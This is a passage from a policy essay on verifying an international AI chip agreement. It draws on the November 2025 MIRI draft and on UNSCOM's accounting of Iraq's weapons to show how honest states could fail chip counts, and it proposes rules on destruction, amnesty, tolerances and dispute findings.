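To find undeclared chips, inspectors would trace the owners and locations of a random sample from manufacture to destruction. Owners of small quantities might be exempt. According to the study, chips already in use would be a challenge, and engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. The study focuses on uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because a much lower threshold could affect ordinary consumers. For example, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

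The draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter. The institute wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Given the ratio above, about 50 gaming cards in one place could exceed that limit.

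Within 120 days, each government would have to submit a register of these groups, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Each government would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity data, satellites, inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market.

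The draft's rules on destruction are especially strict: "Parties do not destroy AI chips without oversight." A broken or surplus chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body had arranged to certify its destruction. This would stop a state from reporting chips as broken and then repairing them for a secret project. But it would also put a state that threw broken chips away in a position like Iraq's after the summer of 1991. The state would have broken the rules by destroying the chips without supervision, and they would still be counted as working.

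Even an honest government might miss the draft's first deadline. It would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. But according to the draft's own appendix, governments would register groups of about 100 H100s by day 100, and groups of about 16 only in the second year. Many governments could therefore be in breach after four months because they were still looking for chips.

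### The legal position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement to limit or count AI chips was in force. The United States and China had agreed only to talk about AI and to make some limited commitments. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that after a September summit in Washington the two countries said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also announced a dialogue due to meet in November. Both governments described its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

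In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these announcements opened negotiations on a chip count. They most resemble the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which governments talk and share information. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for the full agreement.

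In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported AI chips, but it was still a bill in early December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern".

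The department could choose among several methods, including location signals from the chips, statements by companies and periodic audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia is a member of the association. The bill was one of three on chip security that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a senior senator had removed the last obstacle to adding three chip-export bills.

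Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not create a national chip account. It is meant to detect smuggling and covers only chips sent abroad, which leaves out those in American data centres. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. In 1991 a day's notice was often enough for Iraq to move equipment before inspectors arrived.

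Location signals would also leave some losses unexplained. A chip stops signalling when it burns out, but also when somebody disconnects it from the network in a hidden data centre, and an inspector could not tell from the lost signal alone which had happened.

### How an honest shortfall could arise

A compliant state could have chips missing from its account because some are broken, smuggled or older. The proposals discuss such chips mainly as ways for a state to evade the rules. The innocent explanations below are inferences from the proposals, ordinary business practice and Iraq's experience, except where a source is named.

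The most ordinary reason a compliant state could fail a count is that technicians throw away failed circuit boards without recording it. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a large country would constantly dispose of them. If the average chip lasted four years, a country with a steady stock of a million would retire 250,000 a year. If owners failed to document one disposal in ten, 25,000 chips would be unaccounted for within a year.

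Inspectors could compare a state's reported losses with normal failure rates, but this would show only whether the total was plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that between 1 and 3 per cent of chips fail each year. A state with a million chips would then lose roughly 20,000 to 60,000 in two years. A state that lost 20,000 could hide another 40,000 and report the same total as a state that had lost 60,000 and reported them all.

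Some missing chips may be faulty ones that were replaced under warranty. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty board, its shipping records may show two boards, although the customer never had more than one that worked. The state would then have to explain an extra chip in any count based on shipments.

Resale could also create a gap without anyone breaking the rules. A company might replace a large cluster and sell the old chips to universities and small firms. Under the November 2025 draft, groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the register, and 25,000 H100s would make about 1,563 such groups. All of them might be legal, but the government would have to find the new owners to prove it. If inspectors compare all the chips a country has ever bought with a register that omits small groups, the totals will not match even if everyone obeys the agreement.

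Private firms also smuggle chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and advanced AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. That amount would buy about 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, although some of the money presumably paid for other equipment.

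Smuggling could make two countries' records wrong at once. The country that the chips left would have fewer than its records showed, and the country that received them would have chips it had never declared. Both governments might be unaware of the cause. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government's failure to report a company's violation could indicate complicity. That suspicion is reasonable if the violation involves a huge data centre, but a government may fail to report smuggling because it has not discovered it.

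Chips bought before an agreement existed would be another problem, because their owners may have had no reason to keep detailed records. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. Makers' and distributors' sales records could identify the first buyers, but not necessarily anyone who bought the chips later. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps trace many existing chips. If they could trace 95 per cent of four million, 200,000 would still be unaccounted for.

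Finally, somebody might destroy chips in secret to avoid embarrassment. A company that had bought smuggled chips might shred them shortly before the first declaration was due, then say it had never owned them. Its government would unknowingly include that lie in the national account. Iraq's false account of the anthrax dumped near Saddam's palace began in a similar way. If inspectors later found a sales record, they would catch the country in a false statement about chips that no longer existed.

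### An invented chip balance

An invented example shows how much a small gap could matter. A state has acquired 1,000,000 AI chips, and inspectors count 930,000. The state says it has lost the other 70,000, and records or scrap confirm 45,000 of those losses. The same material balance that UNSCOM used for Iraq's weapons gives:

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 45,000 = 25,000

The 25,000 chips unaccounted for are 2.5 per cent of the total. They could be in rubbish dumps or in a secret data centre. Suppose each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that during training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could perform:

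25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost 90 times the November 2025 draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Working together, the chips would pass the limit in about 28 hours. They would reach 10²², the level at which training needs approval, in about 17 minutes.

A gap of 25,000 chips would also matter under the less strict proposals. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. In rough calculations of inspection costs, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year.

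Even a much better account might not satisfy the draft agreement. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 imported Scuds. The table applies that standard, and a stricter one, to the same million chips.

| Share of chips unaccounted for | Number of chips | Operations possible in 100 days | Compared with the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in the example | 25,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 86 times |
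| 0.24%, as with Iraq's imported Scuds | About 2,440 | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 times |
| 0.03% | About 290 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Equal |

To rule out a banned training run within 100 days, inspectors would have to account for all but about 290 of the million chips. A large country with many private chip owners probably could not meet that limit, however honest its government. Nearly every compliant state would therefore have a gap big enough to conceal a violation, so, as in the earlier probability example, the gap would be very weak evidence of cheating. But other governments could not safely ignore it, because a state with such a gap might be hiding chips.

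A higher limit would make this easier. If governments worried only about groups of 10,000 chips or more, an account of a million chips accurate to within 1 per cent would be good enough. But they would have to accept smaller secret training runs, which could become more dangerous as training methods improved.

The draft's rule on broken chips could also make the gap larger than 25,000. If the state had lost all 70,000 chips after the agreement took effect and nobody had certified their destruction, they would all count as working, even if records persuaded inspectors that 45,000 of them were gone. On paper, the missing chips could then perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

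### How chips differ from Iraq's weapons

The information about chips here comes mainly from Scher and colleagues, and the comparisons with Iraq's weapons are inferences. Chips should in several ways be easier to account for than those weapons were. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could therefore get production and sales figures from outside the country they were inspecting.

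Imported AI chips are more like Iraq's imported Scuds, which inspectors could check against the supplier's records, than its anthrax. Chips that a country makes for itself would be harder to check. China's chip industry is growing, and if inspectors had to rely on its production records, they would face a problem like the one UNSCOM had with the warheads Iraq built itself.

Serial numbers would help too, because inspectors could match a discarded board with a readable number to a particular sale. But that would not work if somebody had shredded or melted the boards. Baker considers the possibility of a state falsely reporting that it had melted its chips. UNSCOM had the same problem with the ingots that Iraq said had been rockets.

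Large groups of working chips are also hard to hide. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 25,000 would need 17.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could therefore look for signs that the missing chips were running together, even if they could not trace each one. Inspectors in Iraq had no equivalent test for mustard shells, which needed no electricity and could have stayed in a bunker for years.

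A cheating state could avoid this test by dividing 25,000 chips among 25 buildings, with the chips in each drawing about 0.7 megawatts. Baker and colleagues note that methods for spreading training over many smaller clusters are increasingly successful. A state could also leave the chips switched off until it needed them. Baker's idea of storing old chips until they are obsolete assumes that they become less useful with time. They do become slow compared with newer chips, but they can still exceed a fixed limit on operations.

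In other ways, AI chips would be harder to account for than Iraq's weapons. Resolution 687 banned every chemical shell in Iraq, so finding even one proved a breach. AI chips are legal, so if inspectors found some of the missing ones in a university laboratory, they might learn only that the university had bought them second-hand. Iraq's government also owned its weapons and controlled the places where it kept them, yet it still lost track of thousands. Most AI chips belong to private organisations that can buy, sell and discard them without asking the government.

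The danger from the missing chips also depends on whether anyone can use them together. A single chemical shell can kill people, but 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, even on fairly optimistic assumptions. The chip account would show the same gap whether the 25,000 missing chips were scattered among 1,563 unconnected owners or held by one organisation. The scattered chips would pose little threat of a banned training run, while an organisation that had them all could exceed the limit in little more than a day.

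## Rules that could protect compliant states in a chip agreement

Iraq destroyed its weapons without witnesses, could not correct its first false declaration without making its position worse, and had no assurance that a full account would end the sanctions. A chip agreement could include rules to protect honest states from each of these problems, but those rules may also help states that cheat.

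The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed text to test. It covers chip destruction, inspections of suspected sites and disputes between members, but it has no rule for an honest state that cannot account for all its chips. Most of the additions suggested below are inferences from Iraq's experience, not their proposals.

### Destruction in front of witnesses

Article V(7) of the draft already bans destroying chips without oversight, the kind of rule Iraq most needed. Baker suggested that cameras could supplement inspectors.

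Inspectors could witness the destruction of retired chips with relatively few visits. A country that retired 250,000 chips a year in batches of 5,000 would need 50 visits, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, by Baker's figures. The burden on owners may matter more, because they would have to store broken boards until an inspector came and could not sell the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason not to throw them away.

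Chips destroyed without a certificate still count as working, and Article V(7) does not set out how a state could remove them from its account. It also has no exception for fire or theft, although Article V(6) lets owners move chips in an emergency and report the move afterwards.

The agreement could allow late certification. Owners would keep their scrap for several years so that inspectors could check the serial numbers. Drilling through a processor, unlike melting it, would ruin the chip but leave the board identifiable. A cheat could attach genuine serial numbers to worthless boards, much as Iraq planted nose cones in 1992, so inspectors would have to examine the processors and memory as well as the labels. Late certification should cost more than ordinary certification, to give owners a reason to wait for an inspector.

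### A period for correcting mistakes

Iraq's early lies made it risky to be honest later, a problem called the cheater's dilemma. A starting period in which governments could correct their chip registers without penalty would reduce that risk. The draft agreement has no similar provision for chips. Article IV(2)(g) requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to report and stop it, but does not provide for leniency in return.

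Suppose a government learns that a company left 2,000 chips off the first register. The penalty is 10 points whether the government admits the error or inspectors find it, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The average penalty for silence is then only 3 points, so the government keeps quiet. If the penalty for a voluntary correction were 1 point, the government would do better to report the error.

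If the agreement excuses errors that governments correct, a cheating government could leave a cluster off the register and call it a mistake only when inspectors came close to finding it, much as Iraq usually admitted only what inspectors could already prove. The agreement should therefore excuse an error only if the government reports it before inspectors ask about it and produces the chips or evidence of what happened to them.

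The correction period could also end sooner for large clusters, because a government could easily overlook 20 chips in a laboratory for a year but not a huge data centre. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out a timetable under which governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. They warn that staged deadlines may give states more opportunities to hide chips, and a correction period carries the same risk.

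A one-year amnesty would have covered Iraq's admission of March 1992, which came 11 months after its first declaration. But Iraq was still hiding its biological programme then, and it had originally lied because it expected weak inspections. An amnesty gives a government little reason to confess while it still expects its lie to work.

### How many missing chips to tolerate

The draft specifies no acceptable shortfall. Nuclear inspectors do work with one. The IAEA's inspections are meant to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for a bomb, and Baker notes that reported diversions in Yugoslavia and South Korea involved far less. A chip agreement could likewise base its tolerance on what the missing chips could do before other evidence revealed them:

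Tolerance = training limit ÷ (operations per chip per day × days until detection)

Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than that used in the earlier chip balance, so the numbers below are stricter.

| Training run to prevent | Chips tolerated if detection takes 7 days | 30 days | 100 days |
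|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,670 | 390 | 117 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 16,700 | 3,900 | 1,170 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 167,000 | 39,000 | 11,700 |

The faster inspectors can find missing chips, the more chips a country can be allowed to lose track of. But even if inspectors could find them within a week, the draft's limit would allow a country with a million chips to lose track of only 0.17 per cent of them. UNSCOM's accounting of Iraq's imported Scuds would not have met that standard.

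Governments could keep 10²⁴ operations as the legal limit but base the tolerance on a larger run. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous, and they estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. However, that safety margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the operations needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a tolerance of 11,700 chips would have to fall to 1,300 after two years.

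A cheating state would try to stay just within the tolerance, and it could hide a few more chips every year unless inspectors added up losses over the life of the agreement. Allies could also pool their hidden chips. A state with 117 chips would need 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but ten such states together would need only ten days. The tolerance should excuse only unexplained losses, so that a hidden cluster is still a violation even if it is small enough to fall within the tolerance.

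### Evidence the state does not control

Supplier records could be as useful for chips as they were for Iraq's imported Scuds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which firms document every transfer along the supply chain and inspectors audit the factories' inventories. Article V(4) of the draft lets the technical body require such records for chip transfers. Companies would have to reveal their customers, and a cheating state could still buy smuggled chips or make its own.

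*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs, along with ways to evade those methods, such as building a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use. The paper assumes that the state under suspicion is hiding something. An honest state needs the same methods to show that no large cluster of chips is running, and a search that finds nothing helps it only if the search would probably have found one.

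Inspectors' own estimates can also create a false shortfall. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors might estimate a data centre's calculations by assuming its chips run very efficiently. An honest operator with less efficient software would then seem to have done work it could not account for. Baker and colleagues recommend realistic estimates and technical help for the operator.

Article X(3) allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours of approval. Approval requires consensus on the draft's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or one that might clear its rival. Each country would also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Twenty would be too few to check 25 buildings that might each hold 1,000 chips.

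The draft's challenge inspections follow those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever carried out one of those inspections. Requesting one amounts to accusing a state of cheating, so a compliant state should be able to invite inspectors without anyone's approval, as South Africa did. The inspectors would have to choose the sites, because otherwise a cheating state could show them 20 empty warehouses. Inviting inspectors would still carry the security risk Saddam feared, because Article X(4) gives the United States and China all the inspection results.

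Staff may know what happened to missing chips, but they need protection from their own government. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so nobody can tell who has talked. Article X(2) protects people who report violations and offers them asylum. It does not mention witnesses who support a state's account, such as a technician who shredded the chips.

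Rewards and asylum could also attract another fabricator like Curveball. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding only allegations that can be independently confirmed. Inspectors should also question the source directly.

### "Unresolved" as a separate finding

Article XI of the draft, on disputes, does little to stop governments from treating missing chips as hidden ones, as they did with Iraq's weapons. A state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Five days might be enough to explain an odd power reading, but not to trace thousands of discarded boards through scrap dealers. If the dispute continues, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for more documents and closed technical meetings. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members use force.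 The article has no provision for evidence that remains inconclusive.

The technical body could instead report "violation" when it has evidence of a breach and "unresolved" when evidence is missing. For each unresolved item, it should state what the missing chips could do, what evidence would resolve it, and how often it finds similar gaps in states it has good reason to think are honest. Without that last figure, governments cannot tell how suspicious a gap should make them.

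Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to inconclusive findings. Inspectors would start by asking for clarification, then investigate more intensively and with more intrusive methods. In extreme cases they could demand that a state switch off its declared clusters during the investigation. Even simple questions can expose a false story. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA some suspicious material was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated it was for filtering acid.

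A cheating state might be happy to stay "unresolved" for years. To deter states from combining many ambiguous breaches into a serious one, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, but these would also punish honest states with poorly kept records. More inspections are a better automatic response, because an honest state would lose time and some privacy, while a cheat would risk discovery.

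Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That makes sense if the state has something to hand over, but not if its records no longer exist.

### Relief that follows from defined steps

Even a state that answered every question would need to know what it would get in return. Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI projects, including cyberattacks and military strikes, but these actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased. Article XI sets no such end point for sanctions or extra monitoring. The Executive Council makes active decisions by consensus. If lifting a restriction counts as an active decision, the United States or China could keep the restriction in place alone, as any permanent member of the Security Council could under Resolution 687.

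Article XII also lets a single member use force if it has "credible evidence" of a dangerous project. The council reviews the action, but the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A state could therefore satisfy the technical body and still be attacked by a member that remained unconvinced. Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile seven years earlier.

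A fairer agreement would make restrictions expire on a fixed date unless the council voted to renew them, and would attach a benefit to each defined step. For example, a state that accounted for half its missing chips could resume importing replacements. As a precedent, Baker describes how the IAEA relaxes its checks on declared nuclear facilities in some states once it has concluded that they have no undeclared ones. The agreement could also state that an accounting gap alone is not "credible evidence" under Article XII.

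Members would lose some leverage under these rules. A cheating state could also complete the easy steps, collect the benefits and stop before the hard ones, so members should deliver benefits in small instalments that they can suspend. No wording could entirely remove the assurance dilemma, because a powerful government might break its promise of relief.

### When false accusations seem the lesser evil

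Scher and colleagues could object that these protections are too generous. They think superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and write that its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A verifier who agrees may prefer wrongly accusing many honest states to clearing one that cheats.

How far to go depends on the harm of each error. If a response would stop a cheat, it is worth taking when

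chance of cheating > harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of missed cheating)

The harm of a false accusation depends on how the verifier responds, and can range from the nuisance of an unnecessary inspection to the deaths caused by an unnecessary air strike. The units of harm in the table are invented.

| Response | Harm if the state is honest | Chance needed if missed cheating does 1,000 units of harm | Chance needed if it does 100,000 |
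|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspection | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Sanctions | 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Military strike | 1,000 | 50% | 1% |

The greater the danger, the less evidence is needed to justify each response. In the last column, a verifier would bomb a state that was 98 per cent likely to be innocent. If 100 states each had a 2 per cent chance of cheating, the verifier would bomb all of them, and on average 98 would be innocent.

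That column may understate the harm of a mistaken strike, because an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. If the harm of such a strike were also 100,000 units, the verifier would again need a 50 per cent chance that the state was cheating before it attacked.

False accusations can also lead verifiers to miss real cheating. If governments see an honest state punished after it admits a mistake, they will hide their own mistakes. More honest states will then have unexplained gaps, which makes them harder to tell from cheats. A verifier who fears hidden clusters therefore has its own reasons to protect honest disclosure. This argument is weaker when a cluster could do great harm within days, because better disclosure may come too late to help.

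### A late admission of 25,000 scrapped chips

Suppose the state in the earlier chip balance admits in the agreement's second year that companies scrapped its 25,000 missing chips without witnesses. Under the draft, it has broken Article V(7), some of its registers have probably been wrong, and on paper it still has 25,000 working chips outside declared facilities. The council could require it to surrender hardware. Giving up 25,000 H100s would cost about $780 million at 2025 prices and would not remove the scrapped chips from the account. A government that expected these consequences might well decide not to disclose the scrapping.

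Under the rules suggested here, a one-year correction period would already have ended. The state would face a modest penalty for the undocumented destruction, much smaller than if inspectors had discovered it. The technical body would report a violation of the destruction rule and list the chips' whereabouts as unresolved. Suppose scrap dealers still have 15,000 of the boards, with serial numbers that match the sales records, but have melted the other 10,000.

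Those 10,000 chips exceed every tolerance based on a run of 10²⁴ operations. If governments are concerned only about runs of 10²⁶ operations, and expect to detect one within 100 days, the tolerance is 11,700 chips. The 10,000 chips fall within that limit, so the state faces no further penalty, although inspectors can keep looking.

Under the stricter tolerance, inspectors have to search. Assume they start with a 20 per cent suspicion that the chips are in a secret data centre, and that their search would find such a place 90 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, their suspicion falls to about 2.4 per cent:

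(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

If missed cheating would do 1,000 units of harm, a 2.4 per cent probability of cheating justifies more inspections but not sanctions. If it would do 100,000, the same probability is enough to justify a strike, so an honest state is still in danger after a thorough search. A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce the probability to about 0.25 per cent, which is too low for a strike but still enough for sanctions. If the state could have split the chips among small sites, so that one search had only a 30 per cent chance of finding them, the first search would leave the probability of cheating at 15 per cent.

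A cheating state could give the same account after scrapping 15,000 chips and hiding 10,000. Inspectors would have to treat it like the honest state until a search, a power reading or a witness exposed it. The hidden chips would need about 117 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which might give inspectors enough time to find them, but only about 28 hours for a run of 10²⁴.
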